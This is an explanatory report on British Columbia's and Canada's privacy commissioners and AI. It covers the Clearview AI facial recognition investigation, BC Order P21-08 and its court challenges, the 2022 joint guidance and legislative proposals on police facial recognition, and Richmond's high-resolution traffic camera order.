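# British Columbia's Privacy Commissioner and Canada's Joint Guidance on Police Facial Recognition and Generative AI

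## The commissioner's powers and the Clearview AI case

In Canada, the federal government and each province and territory have their own privacy commissioner or ombud, who oversees that government's privacy laws. These offices sometimes publish guidance together, including two documents on artificial intelligence. In May 2022 they issued guidance for police on facial recognition, software that compares a picture of a face with a database of faces to identify the person. In December 2023 they issued principles for generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text and images on request. British Columbia's Information and Privacy Commissioner joined in issuing both.

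Neither document is binding by itself. Guidance is the commissioners' explanation to police or companies of how they read existing laws. *Canada's New Children's Privacy Code* (2026), a Canadian Privacy Law Blog post about a later federal code, explains that a commissioner cannot create new legal duties just by publishing a document. British Columbia's commissioner can also issue orders, which are binding decisions in particular cases, but the federal commissioner cannot. This is the main reason a provincial office matters so much in the joint work. Clearview AI, an American company with a search engine for faces, has been fighting one of BC's orders in court since 2022.

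### Who answers to whom

The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia (OIPC BC) is independent of the government, and the commissioner is an officer of the provincial legislature. The office enforces two statutes. The Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (FIPPA) covers the province's public bodies, from ministries to city halls, and the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) covers private organizations. Under PIPA, a company needs a person's consent before it collects, uses or discloses information about them, unless the Act makes an exception. The company's purpose must also be one that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The commissioner can open an investigation without waiting for a complaint and can end it with an order, which the organization must obey unless a court sets it aside.

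The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) oversees the private sector under the federal Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). An investigation under PIPEDA ends in findings and recommendations. If the company refuses to follow the recommendations, the OPC has to ask the Federal Court for an order. It did so in 2026 after Google refused to de-list certain search results (Global News, *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over 'right to be forgotten' case*, 2026).

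Police forces in BC answer to different privacy commissioners. Municipal forces such as the Vancouver Police Department are public bodies under FIPPA and answer to OIPC BC, which can order them to stop an unlawful collection of data. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) is a federal force that also serves as BC's provincial police and patrols many of its cities and towns under contract, including Vancouver's neighbour Burnaby. The federal Privacy Act governs its handling of personal information even in those roles, and complaints go to the OPC, which can only recommend that it stop an unlawful collection.

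Joint guidance lets the commissioners give police and companies the same advice across jurisdictions. Signing it doesn't change any office's powers. If a municipal police force in BC ignored the guidance, OIPC BC would still have to decide whether the force had violated FIPPA, and no other signatory could make that decision.

Michael McEvoy was BC's commissioner when both documents came out. Michael Harvey, the current commissioner, backed the 2022 statement when he was commissioner of Newfoundland and Labrador. Harvey (2026), in *Speech to 3rd Annual Vancouver International Security Summit*, defended consent as a cornerstone of privacy law but complained that it had become "warped beyond recognition", since people face terms they cannot understand and controls that may do nothing. The problem with Clearview was simpler because the company never asked people for their consent.

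### Three billion faces

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021) gives the fullest account of how the system works. In a process called scraping, a crawler visits public web pages, including Facebook, YouTube and Instagram, and copies any image in which it detects a face, along with the page's title and link. A neural network then reduces each face to a faceprint, a set of numbers (512 in Clearview's case) that represents its features. When a police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, the software computes a faceprint from it, compares that with all the stored ones, and returns the matching images with links to their source pages. A linked profile page will often give the person's name and address, although Clearview stressed that it held neither.

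Press reports in early 2020 revealed that Canadian police were using Clearview's tool. That February, the OPC and the commissioners of BC, Alberta and Quebec announced a joint investigation. Legally, each office conducted its own investigation under its own statute, but their staff shared the work. They found that police forces and other organizations across Canada had opened 48 accounts, most of them free trials, and run thousands of searches. Only the RCMP had paid. Clearview cut off all Canadian users except the RCMP in March 2020 and left the Canadian market in July.

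The four offices published their findings in February 2021. By then the database held more than three billion images. Clearview did not record the country, so the number showing people in Canada was unknown, but the commissioners thought it nearly certain that millions did, including images of children. They found that Clearview had broken the law in two ways. It did not have consent, and its purpose, "mass identification and surveillance of individuals by a private entity", would have been unacceptable even with consent. People had posted the pictures for unrelated reasons, the results would often be used against them, and the vast majority of them would never have anything to do with a crime.

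Clearview replied that the harms were hypothetical and no worse than those of a Google search for someone's name. It also cited murder and child exploitation cases that its tool had helped police investigate, and said that police were responsible for any mistake in using a match. The commissioners accepted that facial recognition can help with serious crimes. But they said that police have legal powers to collect information, within limits set by the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and that a company selling to police does not acquire those powers from its customers.

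### Accessible is not the same as available

Clearview's main defence on consent was that the pictures were already public. PIPA has an exception for "publicly available" information, but the regulations define the phrase more narrowly than ordinary speech does. The definition covers certain directories, registries open to the public, and a "printed or electronic publication" such as a magazine, book or newspaper. Clearview argued that a public blog or an open social media page is also a publication.

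The commissioners disagreed. Social media pages change all the time, and the people who post on them keep some control because they can delete a photo or close an account to strangers. Courts treat privacy statutes as quasi-constitutional and therefore read exceptions to them narrowly, while Clearview's interpretation would have counted nearly everything online as a publication. So anyone may look at a graduation photo on an open Instagram account, but a company still needs consent to copy it and compute a faceprint.

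### The RCMP as a customer

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) investigated the RCMP separately, under the Privacy Act. Its June 2021 special report to Parliament, *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward*, also included the commissioners' draft guidance for police. The RCMP had bought two Clearview licences in October 2019, and its members had used at least 19 accounts to run searches. The RCMP first told the OPC, wrongly, that it was not using Clearview. It later said publicly that it used the tool mainly to find and rescue children who were victims of online sexual abuse, but it could not satisfactorily account for the vast majority of its searches. According to the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, as quoted in Daily Hive's *RCMP violated Canadian privacy act with facial recognition technology*, the RCMP reported 78 uses, while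 Clearview's records showed 521.

The OPC reasoned that a federal institution may collect only information that relates directly to its programs, that those programs must respect the law, and that buying unlawfully collected information therefore falls outside them. The RCMP disagreed, arguing that the Privacy Act did not expressly require it to check whether a supplier had complied with PIPEDA and that such a duty would be unreasonable. It still agreed to improve its training and its vetting of new tools. The OPC could not compel the RCMP to accept the finding, and asked Parliament to write the duty into the Act. Because the OPC was interpreting a federal statute and not FIPPA, the question remained open for municipal forces.

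### Order P21-08

Clearview rejected the commissioners' recommendations. In May 2021 it offered to stay out of Canada for another eighteen months, but said it could not remove Canadians from its database because a photograph does not reveal where a person lives.

McEvoy had noticed that Clearview was saying something different in the United States. While defending a lawsuit in Illinois, the company had told the court that it had blocked searches of photos geolocated in that state and built a "geofence" around it. It would no longer make faceprints from images whose metadata pointed to Illinois, or from websites with words such as "Chicago" in their addresses. In September 2021, McEvoy asked why Clearview could not do the same for BC. The company answered that the Illinois measures relied on "very rough proxies" and that what the commissioners wanted "simply cannot be done".

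The Information and Privacy Commissioner for BC's *Order P21-08* followed on December 14, 2021. "This is not a question of cannot but rather will not", McEvoy wrote. The order has three parts:

- Clearview may not offer clients in BC a facial recognition service that draws on images and faceprints collected from people in the province without their consent.
- It must make best efforts to stop collecting, using and disclosing such images and faceprints.
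- It must make best efforts to delete the ones it already has.

McEvoy gave Clearview until January 25, 2022 to comply and send written proof. He expected at least the safeguards it had given Illinois, which was a modest minimum. Clearview was right that such filters are imprecise. They would miss a picture of someone in Victoria if it were stored on a server in California with no location data attached. But the order requires only best efforts, and Clearview had a weak case for calling a second filter impossible after building one for Illinois.

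Alberta and Quebec issued similar orders that month. Daniel Therrien, then the federal commissioner, could not issue such orders. He argued in a statement from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that all Canadians should have "equal access to the same quick and effective corrective action", though that action proved slower than he suggested.

### In the British Columbia courts

Clearview asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia, the province's trial court, to set the order aside. A judge rejected every ground in December 2024 (2024 BCSC 2311), and the Court of Appeal dismissed the company's appeal on February 18, 2026 (2026 BCCA 67). Justice Iyer (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel of three in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*.

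Both sides agreed that BC could regulate Clearview only if the company had a "real and substantial connection" to the province. It plainly had one before July 2020, because it was marketing its product there. For the period since, Clearview relied on a 2004 Supreme Court of Canada decision about music downloads, which considered the location of the content provider, the server, the intermediaries and the end user. Iyer thought these factors mattered much less on today's internet. Iyer relied instead on the fact that Clearview's business depends on gathering images of faces everywhere, and on the company's own statement that it could not leave BC out. Clearview had argued that its indifference to geography made the link to BC incidental, but Iyer took this indifference as evidence that the business needed access to BC, as it did to everywhere else.

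The company warned that on this logic a single photograph of a British Columbian would bring any firm in the world under PIPA. Iyer replied that the case before the court concerned systematic collection on a huge scale (30 billion images by 2023). She did not say how much collection would be enough, so a company that scrapes fewer images cannot tell from the judgment whether PIPA applies to it.

The court asked only whether the commissioner's reading of the regulation on the "publicly available" exception was reasonable, not whether it was the only possible reading, and found that it was. Iyer's own explanation was that a newspaper's content comes mainly from its writers, even when readers can comment, whereas users create most of what appears on social media. She also upheld the finding about Clearview's purpose, reasoning that selling a service to police does not make the seller's purpose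 law enforcement, and that Clearview had itself disclaimed responsibility for what happened to people after a match.

The remaining issue was whether the order was reasonable. Clearview called the ban on serving BC clients unnecessary because it had already left the province, but it had left during an investigation and might return. It also called the phrase "best efforts" too vague to enforce. Iyer saw the phrase as a normal way to leave room for the details, and noted that Clearview had never explained why the Illinois measures would not work in BC. She considered the order reasonable because it would require the company to meet with the commissioner and satisfy him about what it could do.

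### Alberta's different answer

In 2025 Alberta's Court of King's Bench heard much the same dispute and also upheld the provincial commissioner's order (2025 ABKB 287). According to Canadian Lawyer's *Clearview AI Inc v Alberta (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, the judge agreed that Alberta's law applied, that the commissioner had interpreted "publicly available" reasonably, and that Clearview's purpose was unreasonable. But he also held that the definition, interpreted this way, unjustifiably limits freedom of expression under the Charter.

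Alberta's exception now covers information that people post online without using privacy settings, according to the law firm Blakes in *Alberta court expands scope of the publicly available exception to consent requirement*. Clearview still lost, because a company that relies on the exception needs a reasonable purpose. The difference between Alberta and BC matters more to other scrapers, because one with a purpose that a court would accept may be able to collect open social media posts without consent in Alberta but may not be able to in BC. The law professor Teresa Scassa connected the ruling to the commissioners' investigation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation*.

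The two courts did not quite contradict each other, because the BC Court of Appeal did not list the validity of BC's regulation under the Charter among its issues. Clearview had used the Charter there as an aid to interpretation. Iyer held that courts may use it that way only when a provision is ambiguous, and the commissioner had considered this one unambiguous. Someone could still challenge the BC regulation directly.

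On April 20, 2026, Clearview applied for permission (leave) to appeal the BC case to the Supreme Court of Canada. The court's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026, no. 42312) lists responses from the commissioner and BC's attorney general on May 20 and Clearview's reply on June 1. It showed no ruling on leave as of June 4. The Alberta case has gone to that province's Court of Appeal, and the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Judicial Reviews* (2021) lists a hearing date of October 9, 2026. The Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface*, written after the BC appeal ruling, reports that Clearview had won only in part on confidentiality in Quebec and that the challenge to the order itself had not yet been decided.

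## The 2022 guidance on police facial recognition

The commissioners' guidance covers police use of services like Clearview AI, which sold access to its own collection of faces, and police use of facial recognition software on pictures they already hold, such as mugshots. A draft appeared in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's June 2021 special report, and the commissioners asked for comments on it by October 15, 2021.

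### The draft and the consultation

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Notice of consultation and call for comments* contained ten questions, six about the draft guidance and four about the law, including whether some uses should be off limits to police. Carolino (2021), in *Privacy commissioners issue draft guidance on police use of facial recognition technology*, reported that Ontario's commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, also wanted to hear whether police should use the technology at all.

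The commissioners received 29 written submissions from civil society, academics, governments, police, lawyers, industry and individuals. They also held meetings, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) lists in *Consultation on police use of facial recognition*. The OPC met police forces, civil society groups, organizations representing marginalized communities and human rights commissioners. Ontario's office held a roundtable, and OIPC BC met local police services. The OPC did not publish the submissions. Several advocacy groups posted their own, but police views are available mostly through the commissioners' summary and testimony in Parliament.

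Most respondents found the draft useful but too general. They wanted advice on particular uses, clearer recommendations on accuracy and retention, more detail about public notices, stricter purchasing and testing requirements, and a formal facial recognition policy at every police force that uses the technology. The final version includes much of this. It has a new section on buying software, calls for annual audits instead of the draft's "regular intervals", and covers what happens to a person's picture after an acquittal.

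Some of the additions match requests in Citizen Lab's *Consultation on Draft Guidance for Police Services' Privacy Obligations* (2021), a submission from fellows of a University of Toronto research group. The fellows wanted police to publish the threshold they use and to delete pictures automatically, without waiting for the person to apply. They also asked the commissioners to write that police "must" disclose such information, but the commissioners kept "should".

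### Two documents on one day

On May 2, 2022, all fourteen offices issued two documents. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy guidance on facial recognition for police agencies* explains how existing law applies to police, from the RCMP to municipal forces. Its *Recommended legal framework for police agencies' use of facial recognition* (2022) is a joint statement in which the offices ask legislators for a new law.

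The commissioners wrote that nobody should read the guidance as "justifying, endorsing or approving" police use of facial recognition, and each kept the right to decide what is lawful in their own jurisdiction. A municipal force in BC could therefore follow every recommendation and still lose a case before OIPC BC.

In *Privacy regulators call for legal framework limiting police use of facial recognition* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia, 2022), McEvoy acknowledged that the technology could bring "significant public safety benefits when used responsibly". He added that it could be "exceptionally intrusive" because a person's facial data is unique and changes little over time.

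### How a search works

The guidance breaks facial recognition software into four parts, which work in sequence:

1. A face detector finds the faces in an image.
2. A faceprint generator measures a face and converts the measurements into a faceprint.
3. A comparator takes two faceprints and calculates a similarity score.
4. A matcher runs the comparator across a database and lists every face that scores at or above a threshold.

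Police mostly want facial recognition for identification, or 1:N matching, which compares a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, with many stored faces. Clearview's searches work this way. Verification, or 1:1 matching, compares a picture with a single stored face to check a claimed identity, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. The guidance focuses on identification.

A search can be live, with the software comparing faces almost as soon as a camera captures them, or it can happen well afterwards, for example on a still from a recording of a robbery. The final guidance also describes a "quasi-live" search, in which the comparison happens later but the system feeds in images automatically. Because nobody chooses whom to search for, such a system could check everyone who walked past a camera last week.

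The threshold determines which mistakes the software makes. Suppose police compare a probe image with 100,000 faces. The numbers below are hypothetical.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given stranger scores above it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wrong candidates per search, on average | about 100 | about 1 |
| Chance of missing a person who is in the database | 2% | 10% |
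| People missed in 1,000 such searches | 20 | 100 |

Raising the threshold removes about 99 strangers from each set of results, but the software then misses five times as many of the people police are looking for. If the person in the probe image is not in the database, every candidate is a false match, and about 63% of such searches would still return at least one at the higher threshold, assuming the comparisons are independent.

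The commissioners say no single threshold suits every purpose. Police should choose one by considering which errors would do the most harm, while keeping the system effective. A search for a missing child might justify more wrong candidates than a search that could end in an arrest.

### Legal authority

Police need legal authority for every stage that involves personal information, including training the algorithm, building the database and collecting the probe image. They must also make sure their suppliers had authority to collect the information they provide. In the Clearview case, the RCMP had denied that this was its job. The commissioners tell police to get a legal opinion before starting and not to proceed unless they have authority and the program adequately respects people's rights.

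A judge can authorize police to use facial recognition by issuing a warrant under section 487.01 of the Criminal Code. There must be reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed or will commit an offence and that the technique will produce information about it. The warrant must also serve the best interests of the administration of justice, and the section applies only where no other statute provides for the search.

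A statute can also give police legal authority to use facial recognition. The Identification of Criminals Act lets police photograph and fingerprint people charged with or convicted of certain crimes. It does not let them collect pictures of the general population. The commissioners did not decide whether police may run facial recognition on mugshots taken under the Act, and wrote that police would need legal advice on that. This is a large gap because, as Citizen Lab noted, several Canadian forces were already using facial recognition to search their mugshots or planning to.

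The third possible source is the common law, the rules that judges have developed in past cases. It can authorize police conduct that falls within a recognized police duty and is reasonably necessary to carry it out. Courts consider how important the duty is, whether police need to interfere with people's liberty to perform it, and how far the interference goes. No Canadian court had yet decided whether the common law authorizes police use of facial recognition.

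Police must also comply with the Charter, which protects people against unreasonable searches. Police conduct counts as a search if it intrudes on a "reasonable expectation of privacy". In the draft, the commissioners presumed facial recognition would generally do so, even though people's faces are visible in public. They removed that presumption from the final version, which says whether facial recognition intrudes on that expectation depends on the circumstances, and that being visible in public does not automatically end a person's expectation of privacy.

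The final guidance is weaker on warrants than the draft. Police will generally need a warrant under section 487.01 if a search intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy and neither a statute nor the common law authorizes it. Under the draft, a force would have started by assuming that this expectation existed, but its lawyers can now argue in each case that it did not.

### Is it necessary, and is it worth it?

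Some privacy laws require police to show that an intrusion is necessary and proportionate, while elsewhere this is policy or good practice. The commissioners recommend the same four-part assessment in either case:

- **Need.** Police should have a specific and pressing objective, supported by evidence. Public safety in general is too vague, and "necessary means more than useful".
- **Effectiveness.** They should have evidence that this particular use is likely to achieve the objective, given what they know about the software's errors.
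- **Minimal impairment.** They should be able to show that no less intrusive method would reasonably do the job.
- **Proportionality.** The benefit should justify the loss of privacy, including the effects on particular groups. Stopping a known terrorist plot would justify more than catching someone who committed minor vandalism.

The commissioners add that some systems, such as those used for mass surveillance, may never be proportionate in a free and democratic society. However, the guidance does not list banned uses, because the commissioners were explaining laws that do not list any.

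Police should work through these questions in a privacy impact assessment, a written study of the project's risks and how to reduce them. They should complete it before using the technology, even in a pilot project. Under this recommendation, officers could not simply sign up for free trials, as many did with Clearview. While preparing the assessment, a force should consult its privacy commissioner (if that office gives advice), the human rights commissioner, and groups that the project could affect, including local Indigenous communities. The force should stop planning if it cannot explain why it needs the system, why the benefits justify the risks, why a less intrusive method would not be enough, and how it will limit the harm. It should also update the assessment when the project changes.

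### Testing the software and checking its matches

Facial recognition can make more mistakes with some groups than with others, often because developers trained it on too few faces from those groups. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group's *Consultation on draft privacy guidance on facial recognition for police agencies* (2021) cites a 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for African American and Asian faces as for white ones. The mugshot database can add to the problem. If police have arrested members of one community more often, its members will make up more of the database and appear in more results, which can lead to still more arrests.

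The commissioners recommend that police buy only from vendors who let independent experts test their algorithms, including for differences by race, gender and age. Police should also test the whole system themselves before deployment and regularly afterwards. They should stop using it if the tests show it is not accurate enough or that error rates vary meaningfully between groups. This is one of the strictest recommendations in the document, but the commissioners did not say how large a difference is meaningful or what error rate is acceptable, so two forces could get the same test results and come to opposite decisions.

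The guidance is also confusing about similarity scores, which it says police should record with each match. It first defines the score as a measure of how alike two faceprints are, but later calls it "an estimate of the probability that a given match is accurate". These differ because the chance that a candidate is the right person also depends on the size of the database and whether the person sought is in it. An officer who took a score of 95 to mean a 95% chance of a correct identification could be badly wrong.

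The commissioners say that police should not let software alone decide whether to detain, investigate or charge someone, and should not act on a match until a trained officer has reviewed it. That officer should know how to compare faces forensically, have enough time to review the number of candidates, and be someone other than the investigator who asked for the search. The draft did not include this last condition, which is meant to prevent confirmation bias, since an investigator with a suspect in mind may see a resemblance too readily. Reviewers can also trust a system too much because its numbers look precise.

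### Records, vendors and deletion

Much of the guidance concerns how a police force controls and reviews its searches. The software should automatically log every search and who ran it, users should not be able to alter the logs, and police should show them to oversight bodies on request. Written rules should set out when officers may search. Police can also buy software that requires a case number and a supervisor's approval before it runs a search. Each year the force should audit its compliance and review whether the program works, for example by counting the arrests, charges and convictions that result. Those figures would not show how many innocent people police had questioned because of a wrong match.

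Contracts should require vendors to comply with Canadian privacy law, disclose where their training data came from and submit to audits. Vendors should not keep the pictures that police send them, train their software on them or add them to a database for later searches. Police should crop a probe image so that the software searches only for the person of interest, encrypt the data, and keep it apart from other records as far as possible.

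A force should decide at the outset who may go into its database and remove anyone who no longer fits the criteria. If it included someone because of a criminal charge, it should delete the picture after an acquittal, another outcome without a conviction, or a pardon, even if the person does not ask. Where police may lawfully keep the picture for another purpose, they should make it inaccessible to the facial recognition system. The system should not store probe images after a search, and police should not keep pictures of bystanders. They may keep lawfully collected evidence separately, and may hold some images longer for testing if strictly necessary.

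Police cannot always tell suspects about an investigation, but they can tell the public about the program. The commissioners want each force to publish:

- a policy on when it will and will not use facial recognition
- a plain-language explanation of the system, including its threshold and where its pictures come from
- a summary of the privacy impact assessment and the results of accuracy and bias tests
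- information about vendors and data-sharing agreements
- annual figures on the number of searches, the program's effectiveness and the demographic makeup of the database

People should normally get notice when police add them to a face database, and signs should warn of facial recognition in public spaces. Police can skip either notice if it would defeat the purpose of collecting the images.

### The law the commissioners wanted

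The commissioners went further in the joint statement because there they could recommend rules that did not yet exist. They compared faces with DNA and fingerprints, which have their own statutes, and argued that general privacy principles leave police too much discretion over such an invasive technology. They would accept either amendments to the privacy laws or a separate act, as long as the result had four elements.

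First, the commissioners would have the law list the permitted purposes for police facial recognition and forbid all others. In criminal investigations, they would limit its use to compelling purposes, such as investigating serious crimes, and require even those searches to be targeted and limited in time. The law could also allow searches for missing persons and low-risk administrative tasks, such as blurring faces in video before its release. It would ban some uses whatever the purpose, including monitoring peaceful protesters and any use that can result in mass surveillance. It would also prohibit police from indiscriminately gathering faces, online or elsewhere, for a database.

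Second, police would have to show that each deployment was strictly necessary and proportionate. This would make the guidance's assessment a legal duty everywhere in Canada.

The third element is independent oversight. Police would have to send their privacy impact assessments to an outside body, and either get its approval for a program or notify it in advance. Notice is the weaker option, since it does not stop a program unless the body can intervene. The commissioners pointed to Quebec, where organizations must tell the regulator before they create a biometric database and the regulator can block it. They also wanted the oversight body to be able to inspect and issue orders, which would be a bigger change for the RCMP than for BC's municipal forces.

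Finally, the law would contain privacy protections, including rigorous testing, human review, public reporting and limits on how long police may keep images. It would bar police from keeping pictures of innocent people and require ongoing consultation with Indigenous peoples and other groups that experience disproportionate policing.

### Calls for a moratorium and objections from police

Many civil society groups wanted police to stop using facial recognition until such a law existed. In *Consultation response*, written for the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and the London group Privacy International, McPhail and Audibert (2021) worried that guidance would move the debate from whether police should use the technology to how they should use it. EPIC (2021), an American privacy organization, asked whether issuing guidance amounted to tacit approval. The Dais, a Canadian policy institute,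 argued in *Now You See Me* that police should not adopt the technology for now.

The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a Canadian coalition, wanted to ban some uses and suspend others. It considered the draft more thorough than any framework it had seen, but feared that police would publicly promise to examine the guidance while privately carrying on as before. This fear is reasonable, because the RCMP mistakenly denied using Clearview. The coalition also thought police might cite the cost of compliance to ask for bigger budgets.

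McPhail and Audibert had a more specific objection to the recommendation about legal opinions. Lawyers' advice to police is confidential, so the public cannot know whether it was sound or whether the force followed it. Different forces may also get different answers. The final guidance only partly solves this. Under it, police should publish their policies and summaries of their privacy assessments, but neither has to include the legal reasoning.

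Participants responsible for policing had the opposite complaint at Ontario's roundtable in September 2021. According to McPhail and Audibert, they generally worried that parts of the draft went further than existing law justified. Police respondents also told the commissioners that some uses are much less risky than others, and some respondents warned that deletion rules could destroy evidence that might clear a suspect. The final guidance accommodates the concern about deletion by letting police keep lawfully collected evidence outside the facial recognition system.

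The Wire Report's *Toronto Police Service, RCMP disagree with moratorium on facial recognition technology* (2022) covered a parliamentary hearing held four days before the final guidance came out. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, the RCMP's representative supported the commissioners' guidance, but not all of the OPC's findings about Clearview, and said police use of the technology must be "targeted, time-limited and subject to verification by trained experts".

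Therrien answered both sides before the same committee on May 2, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2022). He opposed a complete ban, even a temporary one, because facial recognition can help police solve serious crimes and find missing children. He said that a law with prohibited uses would be a partial ban, and that only legislation could impose a binding moratorium. Even McEvoy, who could issue orders, could not suspend a whole technology. Therrien suggested that the committee ask the RCMP to commit, in the meantime, to the principles its representative had described.

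Therrien told those who found the guidance too general that general advice was still useful and that the commissioners would add to it as police developed particular uses. This left police without specific advice on the searches they were already running.

Therrien and Citizen Lab also disagreed about who should approve a search. Citizen Lab wanted police to get a judge's authorization for investigative searches. Therrien said individual warrants might be appropriate in some cases, but the commissioners' starting point was approval for a whole category of uses. Category-wide approval would be easier for police, but no outsider would check the grounds for each search beforehand. The committee later called for a moratorium on the use of facial recognition by federal police and businesses, except with court authorization or input from the privacy commissioner, according to CTV News' *MPs call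 for tight federal restriction on use of facial recognition technology*.

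## What police, cities and legislators did after the 2022 guidance

The House of Commons ethics committee called for a moratorium in October 2022, five months after hearing from Therrien, but the government did not impose one. The government's main privacy bill of those years, C-27, would have replaced PIPEDA and regulated some commercial AI systems. It had no rules for police use of facial recognition, and it died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

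In *Order F26-01* (January 2026), Harvey repeated the commissioners' complaint that outside Quebec a "patchwork of statutes and case law" governs facial recognition and mostly ignores its particular risks. Police forces continued to decide for themselves whether to use it.

### Mugshots and body cameras

Calgary's police had used facial recognition to search mugshots since 2014, and Edmonton's began in early 2022, before the joint guidance was final. The guidance did not settle whether such searches were legal. In January 2024 Ontario's commissioner published separate guidelines on mugshot databases for police in that province.

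That May, York Regional Police and Peel Regional Police, which serve areas north and west of Toronto, announced a shared mugshot search system from the French company Idemia. They said they had consulted the Ontario commissioner's office. The 2022 guidance recommends such consultation, but the two forces might have done it anyway.

In December 2025, Edmonton's police began a trial of body cameras that check the faces of people nearby against a watch list of about 7,000 names. Reviewers examined matches later, so officers did not see them on the street. This resembles the "quasi-live" searches that the guidance describes. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the force's privacy impact assessment on the day police announced the trial, too late for the early consultation that the guidance recommends.

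### Richmond's cameras

BC's main case since 2022 involves the city government of Richmond, just south of Vancouver, which pays the RCMP to police the city. Richmond had installed traffic cameras at intersections and kept their resolution low to satisfy OIPC BC, according to the city's *Richmond Traffic Intersection Cameras and Proposed Public Safety Camera System*. In 2021 its council complained to the province about "undue regulation" of such cameras. Councillor Kash Heed, a former police officer and BC solicitor general, raised the matter again in 2023. He called the footage from the city's 110 cameras "useless" for police investigations, according to Richmond News' *Richmond council challenges privacy commissioner's ruling on traffic cameras*.

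In July 2024 Richmond sent OIPC BC a privacy impact assessment for a new camera system that would record clear pictures of faces and licence plates. OIPC BC replied that the city had no authority to collect them. Richmond disagreed and asked for an order to settle the question. The commissioner cannot issue one until a public body has started collecting the information, so a city has to risk breaking the law to get a binding answer. Richmond News reported that council voted 7-2 in December 2024 to put the cameras at ten intersections. The city began with a field test at one of them, Minoru Boulevard and Granville Avenue.

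The first three cameras started recording on February 24, 2025, and the city had tried eight models by late May. The cameras recorded continuously and captured tens of thousands of people a day. Nobody watched the footage live, and the system deleted it after 48 hours. Staff used the test to compare models, find blind spots and work out how many cameras an intersection needed. If the full system went ahead, the RCMP would get footage with a warrant or court order and use it to identify suspects. Sample pictures that the city sent to OIPC BC in March showed recognizable faces inside and outside vehicles, and Harvey opened an investigation on May 7.

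### Was it facial recognition?

Richmond told investigators that it did not use facial recognition, and Harvey accepted this. The cameras recorded faces, but no software computed faceprints from them or searched for a match. The city did test licence plate recognition and software that detects the presence of a person or vehicle without identifying anyone.

One of the eight cameras, made by Avigilon, could support facial recognition when used with the company's own video software, but Richmond managed its cameras with software from another company, Genetec. Heed said in a Canadian Press story, republished by the BC freedom of information group FIPA, that the cameras lacked the function. He was wrong about the Avigilon camera, but right that the city was not using facial recognition. Harvey was worried about what might come later, because a city with high-resolution cameras on its streets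 can add facial recognition without most residents noticing.

### Why the city lacked authority

FIPPA lets a public body collect personal information only for reasons listed in section 26. Richmond relied on three of them: law enforcement, the needs of a city program, and the planning or evaluation of a program.

The city's argument on law enforcement began with the wording of the Act, which permits collection "for the purposes of law enforcement" but does not expressly require the collecting body to do the enforcing. Nearby paragraphs, by contrast, refer to programs of a public body. Harvey answered that this reading would let any public body with an interest in crime put the public under surveillance. Earlier decisions by commissioners in BC, Ontario and Nova Scotia had also required a body to have its own legal mandate to enforce the law. The argument from the wording may be the city's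 best in court, because the text gives it some support and the commissioners' decisions do not bind a judge.

Richmond also argued that it did have such a mandate. BC's Police Act requires the city to provide policing, and some city employees, such as crime analysts, work alongside the RCMP. Harvey replied that the Act gives a city three ways to provide policing: it can set up its own force, contract for the RCMP, or pay another municipality to do it. Running cameras for the police is not among them. A city pays for its officers and provides offices and cells, but it does not direct their investigations, and courts have held for more than a century that police officers are not a municipality's agents. Treating the RCMP's work as the city's own would weaken that independence.

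The city then cited the Community Charter, the BC statute on municipal powers, which lets a council provide any service it considers "necessary or desirable". Harvey read this power as subject to the Police Act. "Identifying criminals is the work of a police service, not a municipality", he wrote. He therefore concluded that the cameras were not an authorized city program either, and that Richmond could not collect personal information to plan or evaluate them.

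### Whether the cameras were necessary

Harvey could have stopped there, but he also considered whether the collection would have been necessary if the program had been lawful. Under earlier BC orders, collection must be more than convenient to be "necessary", but it need not be indispensable. Drawing on an Ontario decision about a city's cameras, he also asked whether the problem was real, substantial and pressing, whether the city had considered less intrusive methods, and whether the benefits substantially outweighed the loss of privacy.

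Richmond listed 28 types of crime that the cameras might help solve. It said that search warrants, witness interviews and forensic work left too many suspects unidentified, and that council had made a "political judgment" that the benefits justified the loss of privacy. Harvey found too little evidence that unsolved crime in Richmond was a pressing problem or that ordinary police work was failing. Most of the people recorded would have nothing to do with any crime.

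He also cited research that found surveillance cameras had modest effects, mainly on vehicle and property crime. That research is weak evidence against Richmond's plan, because it mostly measured whether cameras prevent crime, and the city wanted to identify suspects after a crime. Harvey acknowledged that the use of cameras in investigations needs more study.

The city had also failed to notify people properly. Its signs announced "public safety camera testing" but did not mention that the cameras were recording people, or why. The signs faced drivers arriving from the east and west, and none were aimed at pedestrians. Harvey had no complaint about the security of the recordings.

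These questions resemble the assessment of necessity and proportionality in the 2022 guidance, but Harvey took them from earlier decisions. He cited the guidance only later, when discussing the wider risks of surveillance, and nothing suggests that the case would have ended differently without it.

### Order F26-01 and the city's reply

Harvey recommended that Richmond immediately stop collecting personal information through the system, delete all recordings, and dismantle the equipment. OIPC BC sent the city an advance copy of the report on November 12, 2025. Twelve days later, Richmond answered that it would not comply and expected an order. Harvey turned the three recommendations into Order F26-01 on January 14, 2026, and gave the city until February 26 to send written proof of compliance.

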